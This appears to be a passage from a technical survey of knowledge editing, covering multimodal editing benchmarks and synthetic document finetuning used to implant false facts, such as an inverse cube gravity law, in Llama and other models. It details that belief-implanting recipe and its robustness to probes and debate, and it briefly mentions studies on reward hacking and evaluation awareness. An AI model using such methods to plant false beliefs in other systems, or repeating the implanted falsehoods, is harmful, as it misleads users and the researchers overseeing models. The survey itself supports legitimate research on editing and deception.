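*Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) separates two kinds of knowledge in models that take images. One links a picture to an identity, such as a photograph to Lionel Messi. The other links that identity to other facts, such as Messi to his football club. Answering a question about "the person in this picture" requires both links, while answering one that names Messi requires only the second.

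A model can therefore give a wrong answer about a photograph because it misidentifies the subject or because it has a fact about the subject wrong, and an edit can target the wrong cause. *MC-MKE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that mistakes a picture of Messi for the footballer Alexis Mac Allister and so gives the player's club as "Liverpool" instead of "Inter Miami". An edit that moves Mac Allister to Inter Miami would correct the answer about the photograph, but the model would still misidentify Messi and would now also have a false fact about Mac Allister.

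ROME's simple formula can also produce the opposite failure, in which an edit works for the name but not for the photograph. Suppose an editor uses it to change Messi's club from Inter Miami to Liverpool. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, W is the identity matrix, the key at the last token of Messi's name is (1, 0), and the edit makes that key retrieve (0, 1). The prompt "The person in this picture plays for" doesn't contain his name. If the model has recognised Messi by the time it reaches the word "picture", and the key there is (0.28, 0.96), the edit changes the output by (−0.28, 0.28), which is only 28% of the (−1, 1) change for the name. The model could then answer "Liverpool" when given Messi's name and "Inter Miami" when given his picture.

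### MC-MKE: editing the text and asking about the photograph

Zhang and colleagues tested whether edits hold across text and pictures in InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, each built on a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used only facts that the models already knew from both text and pictures. In 982 of their test cases, they edited a fact in text and then asked for the same fact with a photograph in place of the name. They call success on the photograph question "consistency".

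They fine-tuned either the last layer of the language model or the alignment module, their term for the part that does the projector's job. They also tested MEND, IKE and SERAC. These are the results for all except MEND:

| Model | Method | Edited text question | Same fact, asked with a photograph | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Fine-tuning, alignment module | 91.75% | 87.57% | 4.23% |
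| InstructBLIP | Fine-tuning, language model | 99.49% | 90.43% | 3.95% |
| InstructBLIP | IKE | 81.06% | 73.73% | 94.18% |
| InstructBLIP | SERAC | 99.49% | 90.43% | 89.53% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | Fine-tuning, alignment module | 98.78% | 31.67% | 24.81% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | Fine-tuning, language model | 97.35% | 91.24% | 2.01% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | IKE | 30.55% | 21.18% | 91.26% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | SERAC | 97.35% | 91.24% | 91.43% |

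Edits made by fine-tuning the language model seem to carry over well to photographs, but fine-tuning also ruins almost every unrelated answer, so the model may be repeating the new answer to every question. SERAC gets the same scores as fine-tuning on the first two measures because its separate model is a fine-tuned copy of the original, but its classifier stops most unrelated questions from reaching that copy.

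The largest gap, 67 points, comes from fine-tuning MiniGPT-v2's alignment module, probably because of how the test was set up. Both models expect an image, so Zhang and colleagues supplied a plain black one with each text question. MiniGPT-v2's alignment module is a single linear layer that processes only the image, so training it can change an answer only by changing what the language model receives from the image. The "text" edit therefore probably depended on the black image, and in most cases it disappeared when a photograph replaced that image.

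A second set of edits gave the models a new identity for a photograph, for example by relabelling a picture of one person as another. A model that has learned the new identity should answer questions about the picture with facts about the new person. After its language model was fine-tuned, InstructBLIP gave the new name 98.48% of the time but the matching fact only 9.09% of the time. IKE scored best on the follow-up question with both models, at 49.05% and 60.60%. The correct follow-up answer differs from the edited answer, so repeating the edited answer does not help. The low scores suggest that repetition accounts for much of the apparent success in the table.

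### MMKE-Bench: three kinds of edit on three models

According to *MMKE-Bench* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the first benchmark for editing models that take images was MMEdit, from 2023. It used image captions and questions about pictures. Later benchmarks tested knowledge about particular people and things, but soon became too easy. On one of them, VLKEB, ordinary fine-tuning of the LLaVA model reached 99.59% reliability and 95.48% generalization to other images.

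Du and colleagues made the task harder by writing each piece of knowledge as a short description instead of a triple. MMKE-Bench has 2,940 pieces of knowledge and 8,363 images, and covers three kinds of edit:

- Visual entity edits change what a model associates with a person or thing. One replaces the picture of the footballer Zlatan Ibrahimović with one of Wayne Rooney and alters details such as nationality and club.
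- Visual semantic edits change the meaning of a gesture, sign or action. One replaces the picture of an assistant referee's offside signal with the signal for a substitution, and moves the place where play restarts to the penalty spot.
- User-specific edits add personal information, such as a user's connection with a particular toy puppet.

They tested fine-tuning, Knowledge Editor, MEND, SERAC and IKE on BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-1.5 has 7 billion parameters, BLIP-2 is smaller, and the settings for MiniGPT-4 suggest that it also uses a 7-billion-parameter language model. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's averages over the three kinds of edit, with each piece of knowledge edited separately. Portability measures whether the model can use the edited knowledge to answer a further question. For example, after an edit to who designed the Eiffel Tower, the model might be asked for the designer's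 birth year.

| Method | Text reliability | Image reliability | Portability | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language model | 53.75% | 48.54% | 22.94% | 76.87% | 18.03% |
| Fine-tuning, projector | 35.68% | 43.42% | 29.60% | 100.00% | 10.49% |
| Knowledge Editor | 49.71% | 44.54% | 32.17% | 78.00% | 12.49% |
| MEND | 47.81% | 46.33% | 26.54% | 98.03% | 81.20% |
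| SERAC | 35.65% | 33.76% | 24.87% | 99.92% | 99.68% |
| IKE | 67.56% | 61.54% | 33.42% | 65.28% | 18.60% |

The projector row also shows what the unedited model would score on text questions. These questions come without an image in this benchmark, so they never pass through the projector, and training it cannot change the answers. The row's text reliability of 35.68% must therefore be the score before editing. It is well above zero because Du and colleagues count correct tokens, not complete answers. SERAC's 35.65% is practically the same, so SERAC hardly applied the text edits at all, and its near-perfect locality is a result of that.

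For the methods that do change the text answers, success is only about 1 to 6 points lower on images than on text. On BLIP-2, however, IKE scores higher on images (38.30%) than on text (30.23%). The comparisons are rough because the two sets of questions can cover different details. Side effects differ far more between text and images. Fine-tuning the language model leaves 76.87% of unrelated text answers unchanged but only 18.03% of unrelated answers about images.

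Du and colleagues attribute LLaVA-1.5's higher scores to its size and its better training in following instructions. Much of its lead over MiniGPT-4 existed before editing. The unedited LLaVA-1.5 scored about 10 points higher on text reliability, and IKE raised that score by about 32 points on both models and about 15 points on BLIP-2. The three models differ in too many ways to tell whether size was responsible.

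They also conclude that visual semantic and user-specific knowledge is harder to edit than visual entities. Portability scores for IKE on LLaVA-1.5 support this, at 51.30% for entities, 26.08% for visual semantic knowledge and 22.87% for user-specific knowledge. But image reliability was slightly higher for the last two, and the entity portability test used text questions, while the others required the model to find the right person or object in a combined picture.

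To study sequential editing, Du and colleagues made a series of edits and then tested the first one. When they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5's language model, ten further entity edits lowered image reliability from 48.21% to 43.78%, text reliability from 52.80% to 50.44%, and image locality from 18.16% to 8.09%. When they trained the projector to make semantic edits, image reliability fell from 44.50% to 29.79%. SERAC's text scores stayed almost constant, but hardly any of its text edits had worked to begin with.

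Several findings from text-only models therefore recur in models that take images. Putting the fact in the prompt gives the best reliability but disturbs unrelated answers, models struggle to use an edited fact in a further reasoning step, and fine-tuning loses earlier edits as new ones are added. MMKE-Bench did not test ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, so it does not show whether locate-then-edit methods have the same problems with pictures.

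### ScopeEdit: controlling how far an edit spreads

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaEdit and a new method, ScopeEdit, in *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing*. They extended the idea of an edit's scope to pictures, so that it covers reworded questions, varied images of the subject and other inputs that provide equivalent evidence.

They began with edits that M-ORE, an earlier editor, had made to LLaVA-1.5, keeping only those that succeeded on the original question and picture. Only 62.2% of these also held for reworded questions and varied pictures without changing unrelated outputs. Another 28.6% failed on a reworded question or a varied picture, 7.2% changed unrelated outputs, and 2.0% did both.

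ScopeEdit divides each weight update into two parts, which it keeps in separate sets of directions. The local part is always active and records the correction using keys from the text. The shared part is meant to carry the correction across text and images, and its strength depends on how well the two kinds of evidence agree. For each edited layer, the method compares a text vector with an image vector and calculates

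γ = σ(β(c − τ)) × s.

Here c is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and s is the length of the shorter divided by the length of the longer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, τ is a threshold, and β sets how sharply the gate opens. Suppose τ is 0.5, β is 10 and one vector is half as long as the other. If c is 0.8, γ is about 0.48, so the shared part gets about half its full strength. If c is 0.2, γ is only about 0.02, so the edit relies almost entirely on the local part.

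The word "recursive" in the title refers to how ScopeEdit protects earlier edits. Each part has a matrix P, which starts as the identity and multiplies the gradient of every new edit. After an edit with key z, the method replaces P with

P − PzzᵀP / (1 + zᵀPz).

In two dimensions, an edit with the key (3, 0) changes P from the identity to a matrix with the rows (0.1, 0) and (0, 1). The next edit can then move only a tenth as far along the first direction, which the earlier edit used, but as far as before along the second. The method needs only the current P, not a list of past edits, so the computation per edit stays constant. An edit to LLaVA-1.5 took 0.93 seconds on average, compared with 88 seconds for AlphaEdit.

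Li and colleagues made up to 100 edits, one at a time, on BLIP-2 with 2.7 billion parameters, LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion, and Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, whose sizes they do not give. These are the generalization scores after 100 edits on MMEdit's image-caption task:

| Model | M-ORE, reworded text | M-ORE, varied picture | ScopeEdit, reworded text | ScopeEdit, varied picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 87.75% | 66.31% | 91.75% | 85.48% |
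| LLaVA-1.5 | 93.47% | 78.29% | 94.66% | 86.35% |
| Qwen2-VL | 91.01% | 72.98% | 91.40% | 77.96% |
| Qwen3-VL | 91.80% | 65.38% | 86.98% | 73.75% |

The gap between text and pictures is 15 to 26 points with M-ORE and 6 to 13 with ScopeEdit. ScopeEdit's gap is larger on the two Qwen models than on the older ones, but Li and colleagues used the LLaVA settings unchanged on the Qwen models, so the larger gap may come from the settings rather than the models.

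AlphaEdit transferred poorly. Its reliability was about 99% after 2,000 text edits to Llama3-8B, but 51.98% after 100 caption edits to LLaVA-1.5, where ScopeEdit reached 95.42%. Pictures were not the only difference between AlphaEdit's two tests. In the LLaVA-1.5 test, the keys it protected came from the training sets of MMEdit's two tasks instead of 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Li and colleagues also describe restricting edits to the last seven layers. If they applied this to AlphaEdit, it edited much later layers than its inventors had chosen.

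The result depends on which parts of the model are edited. On the same caption task, editing only LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder and projector gave 65.35% generalization to varied pictures. Editing only the language model gave 81.79%, and editing all three parts gave 90.95%. ScopeEdit's default, which leaves the vision encoder unchanged, scored lower than editing all three.

The gate makes less difference. When Li and colleagues kept the shared part fully active for every edit, generalization to pictures rose from 86.49% to 89.84%, while image locality fell from 91.62% to 89.83%. A version with only one part and no gate scored 78.39% on generalization to pictures, so most of the improvement comes from giving edits a route shared by text and images.

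ScopeEdit's advantage nearly disappeared on VLKEB, which is closer to real use. After 100 edits to LLaVA-1.5, it averaged 78.20% over six measures, compared with 77.92% for M-ORE. Generalization was better for pictures (91.40%) than for text (87.26%), the reverse of the caption results. Image locality was only 51.24%, so even the best editor in this comparison considerably changed the model's outputs for unrelated pictures.

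The background of a varied picture can also mislead an edited model. If an edit about a bird uses a picture taken over water, the model may associate the new answer with the water. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, tested edits under controlled changes of background. Their method, VICE, stores edits in an external memory and retrieves them as worked visual examples for the prompt. They report that VICE made answers much less sensitive to these changes.

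### When the model has to draw the new fact

Some models generate pictures as well as text, so an edited fact should also appear in their pictures. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, tested this on three such models, Ovis-U1, BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2. For example, after a text edit that changed the colour of apples to blue, they asked for a picture of an apple without mentioning its colour. A separate vision-language model then judged whether the picture showed the edited fact. Their benchmark, UniKE, has 2,971 edits to visible properties, such as colour and shape, and to relations a picture can show, such as location and occupation.

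The gap was much larger than in tests where the model only answers questions. Text edits succeeded in up to about 92% of cases, but the best overall score for generated pictures was 18.5%. BLIP3o-4B edited with PMET got that score, with a text efficacy of 76.3%. On Ovis-U1, PMET reached 72.2% in text and 9.7% in pictures. The text test is easier to pass than the picture test because it checks only the first token of the answer, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of about 60 points.

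Gao and colleagues found that asking the edited model to write out the relevant fact before drawing raised the picture score for every combination of model and editor, by up to 18.6 points. The model could therefore produce the new fact as text, but the fact often didn't affect the picture. Their analysis suggests that the problem lies in the connection between the language part and the image generator. In models with a projection between the two, the projection can weaken the edit's effect. In models without one, the effect may still be too weak to override what the model has learned about how apples usually look.

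### Larger and closed multimodal systems

The largest multimodal models of stated size in these experiments have 7 billion parameters. The Qwen models could be larger, but Li and colleagues ran each method on a single graphics processor with 96 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, that memory can hold fewer than 48 billion parameters. The multimodal models tested are therefore much smaller than the largest text-only models that researchers have edited.

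None of these experiments edited a closed system, but they suggest that a closed model that recognises people and things in photographs also has two routes to a fact, and that a test using only names could miss a failure. The size of the gap is much harder to predict, because on open models it ranged from almost nothing to more than 60 points, depending on the method, the model and whether the model had to answer a question or draw a picture.

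Training a model on text and images together from the start might narrow the gap between how well an edit holds in text and in pictures. The models in UniKE process both in a shared network and still show a large gap, but they retain knowledge from earlier training on text alone, so their results don't settle the question. All the tests used still images. In a system that accepts speech or video, a spoken name or a moving face could also bring up the same fact, and an editor would have to test each one separately.

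## A 70-billion-parameter model: weight edits against training on synthetic documents

The multimodal models whose sizes were reported had at most 7 billion parameters, but Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a text-only model ten times as large. In *Believe It or Not*, they implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a dense open-weight model from Meta, and compared prompting, AlphaEdit and synthetic document finetuning (SDF).

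SDF did much better than AlphaEdit, but the facts were far more complicated than those in CounterFact. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that SDF works at 70 billion parameters than that AlphaEdit fails at that size.

### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues sorted the facts by how plausible they should seem to the model before any editing:

| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
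| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days |

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training text ends, so nothing in that text contradicts a false claim about a later event.

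Each of these "facts" is a short story. In the one about cakes, professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, use frozen butter, and add olive oil, vinegar and boiling water to the batter. The extra detail makes a claim more believable and shows what else would have to change if it were true. For example, a story in which gravity follows an inverse cube law has to cover whether a year on Earth would still be the same length.

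### How SDF works

SDF starts from a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting evidence and consequences. A language model then lists kinds of document that could mention the claim, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. It proposes specific documents of each kind, writes them, and revises them once. For each fact, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or some 20 million tokens. Generating them with Claude Haiku 3.5 cost about $80.

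Training on these documents alone makes a model bring up the false claim in them where it does not belong. For example, a model trained on the false claim that a US advisory committee had unanimously backed the drug Relyvrio could mention Relyvrio when a user asked how regulators assess drugs for rare neurological diseases. To limit this, Slocum and colleagues mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts and put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document. The model then learns to bring up the claim unprompted mainly after the tag, which users never type.

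The training itself is next-token prediction, as in the model's original training. For a document with tokens x₁ to x_T, it lowers

−Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, and the sum leaves out the tag. Because the documents are not conversations, a model that uses the claim when it answers a user has already generalized from them.

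Slocum and colleagues trained the model with LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two smaller matrices, B and A. The model then uses W + BA in place of W, with BA scaled by a constant. In their runs, B had 64 columns and A had 64 rows. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, B and A together have about 1 million entries, compared with 67 million in W.

They also tried a version in which BA had rank one, the same rank as a ROME edit. It did much worse after one pass through the documents but worked well after ten. A higher rank therefore does not explain SDF's advantage over locate-then-edit methods. LoRA usually adjusts matrices throughout the model, while AlphaEdit changes one or a few, and that difference could matter more.

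The variety of the documents also mattered. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but used only paraphrases of the universe context, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on questions that required reasoning from the claim. Documents had to agree with the universe context and state the claim clearly, but they did not have to look realistic or cite credible institutions. Training usually began to implant the false facts at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and more documents helped with egregious ones.

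### Three tests of belief depth

Standard editing scores measure whether a model gives the new answer. Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of test to measure belief depth, their term for how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training.

Slocum and colleagues tested generality by giving the model tasks in which the fact mattered but the prompt did not mention it. For the cake claim, they asked for a smart oven's code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from a chain of assumptions) of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. They explain that the estimate depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

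The robustness tests challenged the claim. In one, the system prompt told the model, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked it to answer from common sense. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.

For both sets of tests, Claude 4 Sonnet also judged whether each answer matched the false claim or the true one. Slocum and colleagues dropped ambiguous answers, so a method that makes a model's answers vague can get an inflated score.

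The last test looked at the model's internal state, using a linear probe. A probe of this kind takes the vector h at the final token of a statement and calculates

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

The researchers fitted w and b on 200 true and false statements about topics such as companies and plants, using vectors from layer 35. They then applied the probe to the implanted claims. A claim passed only if the probe classified the false version (450°F) as true and the true version (350°F) as false.

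### Prompting and SDF diverge under pressure

For the prompting method, Claude wrote 20 system prompts for each fact, and Slocum and colleagues used the most convincing one. Prompting and SDF both did well on the generality tests, though less well on egregious facts. AlphaEdit mostly failed the tests. SDF also worked on questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English.

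One implanted fact was an invented theory that traders unconsciously choose prices matching Fibonacci ratios. When asked to repair a trading algorithm, the SDF model based its answer on the theory and cited the fictional economist behind it. The model edited with AlphaEdit mentioned Fibonacci levels, which some real traders use, but not the theory. It also went off task and designed a system of trading alerts.

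SDF held up better than prompting in the robustness tests. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have removed protections for abortion, but the implanted fact was that it had passed by 52% to 48%. When told to answer from common sense, the SDF model still said the amendment had passed, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models said it had failed. In the debate, the SDF model defended the false result with details from its training documents, while the prompted model eventually conceded that its account was "problematic".

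SDF models seem to do more than pretend that a false claim is true. When a wrong answer would have caused real harm, a model instructed to pretend often dropped the claim. SDF models stuck to the claim much more often than that model if it was a subtle falsehood or a false event from before the cutoff.

SDF implanted egregious falsehoods less firmly. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. When Slocum and colleagues showed models the true and false universe contexts side by side and asked which was right, neither SDF nor prompting did well on egregious falsehoods. The probability that the unedited model assigned to the false answer on multiple-choice questions was a good predictor of how well SDF would work, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures.

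SDF models often gave up even plausible false claims when a simulated web search returned the true account. But a search result with the false account was similarly persuasive to the unedited model, so the effect has more to do with how models treat search results than with a weakness of SDF. An SDF edit could still fail in a deployed system that searches the web.

SDF and prompting both passed the standard probe on most facts, but prompted models readily abandoned those facts when challenged, so passing the probe doesn't guarantee a robust edit.

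For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues switched to the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to save computation. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained a probe on 59 of the 60 to classify the remaining one. The probe identified most of SDF's false facts but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. It may have detected something other than falsehood, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. The test also gives no direct evidence about the 70-billion-parameter model.

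### Why AlphaEdit did badly

AlphaEdit changes the object in a simple statement, such as "The optimal temperature for cake baking is 350F". To use it on a story, Slocum and colleagues split the story (the "universe context") into clauses, turned each into a sentence, and had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite the sentences in the form AlphaEdit needs.

Much of the difficulty lay in deciding how much context to leave in each sentence. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" does not identify the amendment. Naming the state, year and topic makes the sentence clear, but AlphaEdit takes its key from the model's internal vector at the last token of the subject, and that vector also reflects the preceding words. The edit therefore ties the new fact partly to that wording. It may only partly change the answer to a plain question about the vote, and might barely change the answer to a less direct one, such as a question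 about clinics in Kansas.

Separate edits also do not show the model how the pieces of a story fit together, whereas SDF's documents connect the claim to its causes and consequences thousands of times. Slocum and colleagues gave AlphaEdit many different rewrites of each clause, but this did not consistently improve the results. They found that AlphaEdit could often implant one aspect of a story but not a coherent whole.

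The method itself may also have worked poorly on this model. Slocum and colleagues describe editing a single layer, whereas Fang and colleagues edited five layers of Llama3-8B. Slocum and colleagues chose their layer by causal tracing, which barely predicted the best layer in GPT-J. They also describe the edited matrix as the up-projection, which comes before the matrix that AlphaEdit normally changes. That could be a slip in the description, but if they did edit that matrix, their version differed from the original in an important way.

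AlphaEdit's poor result could come from the size of the model, the kind of fact or the implementation. The paper's appendices report no AlphaEdit runs on a model of another size and no test of ordinary CounterFact edits on the same 70-billion-parameter model. A few hundred such edits would have shown whether this implementation worked at all.

Testing both simple edits and whole stories on an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family could separate these explanations. If the stories failed at both sizes while the simple edits succeeded, the kind of fact would explain the failure. If the stories worked only on the smaller model, size would matter. *KnowledgeSmith* tested both sizes of Llama 3, but only with multiple-choice questions.

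Results from smaller models suggest that the kind of test explains much of the failure. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model edited with AlphaEdit rarely drew correct inferences from its new facts, though it usually answered direct questions correctly. Slocum and colleagues' generality tests require such inferences, often several steps long, so AlphaEdit would probably have done badly on them at 8 billion parameters too.

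The effort put into each method also differed. Slocum and colleagues refined all three methods and used the best version of each, but SDF had 20 million tokens of purpose-written text per fact, while AlphaEdit had a list of sentences. Rowan Wang, one of the paper's lead advisers, wrote the first version of the SDF pipeline. SDF is clearly the better of the two for implanting a complicated story, but the comparison provides much less evidence about whether AlphaEdit could correct the name of a company's chief executive in a model of this size.

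### SDF from 1 to 72 billion parameters

To test synthetic document finetuning (SDF) at different model sizes, Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. Two of the facts were egregious, two were subtle, and two concerned events before the models' knowledge cutoff.

Slocum and colleagues used three measures. Scores on open-ended questions changed little with model size, but most were already close to the maximum. When a model had to choose between the true and false answers, or between the two universe contexts, larger models favoured the false one at least as often as smaller models did. The researchers suggest that larger models generalize better from a small amount of training text.

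This is much stronger evidence about size than the comparison of GPT-J with GPT-NeoX, because it covers several families and about six doublings in size. A dense model with 500 billion parameters would be a little under three doublings beyond the largest one tested. If false facts are harder to implant in larger models, the effect was too small to reverse the trend up to 72 billion parameters. They could be harder to implant because models resist facts to which they assign low probability, and a larger model should usually assign a lower probability to a false claim.

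But the researchers developed their recipe by trial and error on Llama 3 70B, which later scored highest of all the open models. They could not tell whether that model is unusually easy to change or whether the recipe suits it. Tuning a method on the largest model in a family can also make results appear to improve with size, so the doubt applies to the trend as well as to that model's score. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 (with its reasoning mode off) scored up to about 20% lower on the two harder measures, but differences between families at similar sizes were otherwise mostly small.

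The size series also left out Fermi estimates, debates and probes, the tests that best separated the methods at 70 billion parameters. It measured only whether models accepted the false claims, so we know that SDF can still change what larger models say, but not whether the change is equally deep. The same paper reports a similar upward trend in OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 models.

### Does longer reasoning undo the edit?

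A model that reasons before it answers has more chances to detect conflicts between an implanted fact and its other knowledge, and some AlphaEdit edits failed as the model reasoned. Slocum and colleagues tested SDF on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, with six facts from the same three grades.

The researchers lengthened the model's reasoning in four ways. They asked for up to 30 steps of thought, requested increasingly rigorous analysis, and told the model to think for anywhere from five seconds to a full working day. They also enforced exact token budgets by cutting off reasoning that ran too long and preventing the model from stopping early. In every case, they told the model to question its own knowledge and look for contradictions.

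None of these methods consistently weakened the model's belief in the false facts. In one answer about cakes, the model wrote that 350°F is common advice but still chose the false figure, 450°F. It switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. These switches were usually towards the truth for egregious falsehoods and away from it for more plausible ones.

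The longest reasoning in the test was about 1,200 tokens, or roughly two pages. Beyond that, the model only repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The result therefore covers short reasoning by a 32-billion-parameter model. A stronger model that can usefully reason for much longer might find contradictions that this one missed, especially if its developers had trained it to check its own knowledge.

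Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a model could resist SDF by recognising it. Training a model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about SDF made no difference. Warnings at the top of each document that its contents were false weakened only the egregious facts. But when the researchers trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt told it to pretend that the claims were true, the model still answered truthfully once the prompt was removed. This suggests that SDF could fail on a more capable system if the model treats the documents as material for a role and its ordinary answers stay unchanged.

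### Later tests of SDF

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used SDF to train 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on a different new false fact, with only 10,000 documents per fact. These models served mainly as a benchmark for another method, which trains a model to accept whatever claims its prompt contains. The SDF models were better than those trained with the other method at using their facts in practical tasks and at holding on to them under repeated challenge, which supports the original findings in a smaller model.

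Sutradhar and Roger also found that SDF weakened models' ability to distinguish real names from fictional ones, even though scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same. They gave each model the text "Is e real or fictional? It is", with e replaced by a name, and measured the probability of "real". They then subtracted the average for 24 fictional names from the average for 24 real ones, so a model would score 1 if it distinguished them perfectly and 0 if it could not distinguish them at all. The web text and tag in Slocum and colleagues' recipe might reduce the damage, but they were designed for the different problem of a model mentioning the claim too often.

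Other work casts doubt on how far SDF generalizes. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents changed the sentiment of answers to directly related questions but did not change answers to loosely related questions or behaviour in practical tasks. This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' results, though the subjects of the documents may explain the difference. A model that has learned the wrong baking temperature will probably use it when writing a program for a smart oven, whereas few tasks require an opinion about factory farming.

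*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a more demanding use of SDF. Models that learn to reward hack, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 documents describing a world in which people regard reward hacking by AI systems as helpful to safety research. If the model fully accepted this, learning to reward hack should not have made it misbehave more widely. According to the paper's title, SDF did not provide that protection. The documents contained about 200 million tokens, ten times as many as Slocum and colleagues used for a fact, so SDF is unlikely to have failed for lack of text.

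These mixed results support the view in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers must check each implanted fact individually. A method that successfully implants a baking temperature may not work for a claim about how AI systems are trained.

### Using SDF on larger open models

Several follow-ups used smaller models than the original, so they add little evidence about size. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the newer Qwen3.5-27B, again with rank-64 LoRA but without the tag. The training was meant to make the model produce a particular marker in its output, so the paper shows that researchers can adapt the recipe to newer models and other purposes.

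On much larger models, SDF should face fewer technical obstacles than locate-then-edit methods. It does not require a covariance matrix, a search for the right layer or a key for each fact. In a mixture-of-experts model, an editor also would not have to decide which experts hold the fact. Related tokens in varied documents would pass through many experts, and training could adjust all of them. A reworded question would then be more likely to reach a changed expert. The choice of experts would matter even less if the editor applied LoRA only to the attention layers, which every token passes through.

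This is only an expectation, and having so many experts could cause problems. Each expert would process only part of the new text, so one that rarely handled the subject might change very little. The editor would also need enough memory to hold the whole model, although LoRA greatly reduces the additional memory needed for training.

A model's capability may be a bigger obstacle than its size. Sutradhar and Roger, whose experiments covered models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, warn that more capable models have stronger prior knowledge and may be better at noticing when a claim conflicts with it. The size series up to 72 billion parameters suggests the opposite, but its largest models were far less capable than today's leading systems. A useful next test would be to train a much larger open model on the same documents and repeat the debates and Fermi estimates, using more documents for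 the egregious facts and letting the model reason at length.

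## Closed models changed by fine-tuning: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, GPT-4.1 and Claude

SDF requires only a way to train a model on chosen text, not access to its weights. Some providers of closed models sell such training through a fine-tuning API. The results of two studies seem to conflict on how well these services change what a model knows. In the 2024 study, five models from OpenAI and Google mostly failed to apply new facts when questions were reworded. In the 2025 study, GPT-4.1 adopted false claims about as readily as any of the open models tested.

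### What a fine-tuning API allows and hides

A customer uploads a file of example conversations, each with a user's message and the reply the model should give. The provider trains a copy of its model on the file and gives the customer an address for sending prompts to that copy. The original model stays the same for everyone else.

Customers control very little of the training. When *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) compared two of these services, OpenAI let customers set the learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs (passes through the training file). Google also let them choose an "adapter size", which suggests it trained a small set of added weights, as LoRA does. OpenAI did not say whether it did the same.

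Customers never see the weights, activations or gradients, so they cannot use MEND or any of the locate-then-edit methods. Even SDF is not available in its usual form, because OpenAI's service trains only on the assistant's replies (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025, *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*).

Outsiders also can't run many tests on closed models. Truth probes, causal tracing and measurements of routing shift need the model's internal states. CounterFact scores need the probabilities of two answers, which an API may not return. Outsiders can still judge the model's text, but that can't show whether the model represents a new fact the same way as its other knowledge.

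### FineTuneBench: memorized answers and reworded questions

Wu and colleagues built four datasets, two of new facts and two of changes to existing knowledge. These are examples from each:

| Dataset | Question and answer used in training | Test of generalization |
|---|---|---|
| News | Temperature at the first pitch at Dodger Stadium on September 8, 2024: 103 degrees | The same question, reworded |
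| Fictional people | Weight of Zihipel: 189 pounds | The same question, reworded |
| Medical guidelines | Minimum age for routine RSV vaccination in healthy adults: 75 (previously 60) | Advice for a healthy 72-year-old |
| Code | Name of a function in the Scikit-Learn library: chi_squared (really chi2) | Write a line of code that uses the function |

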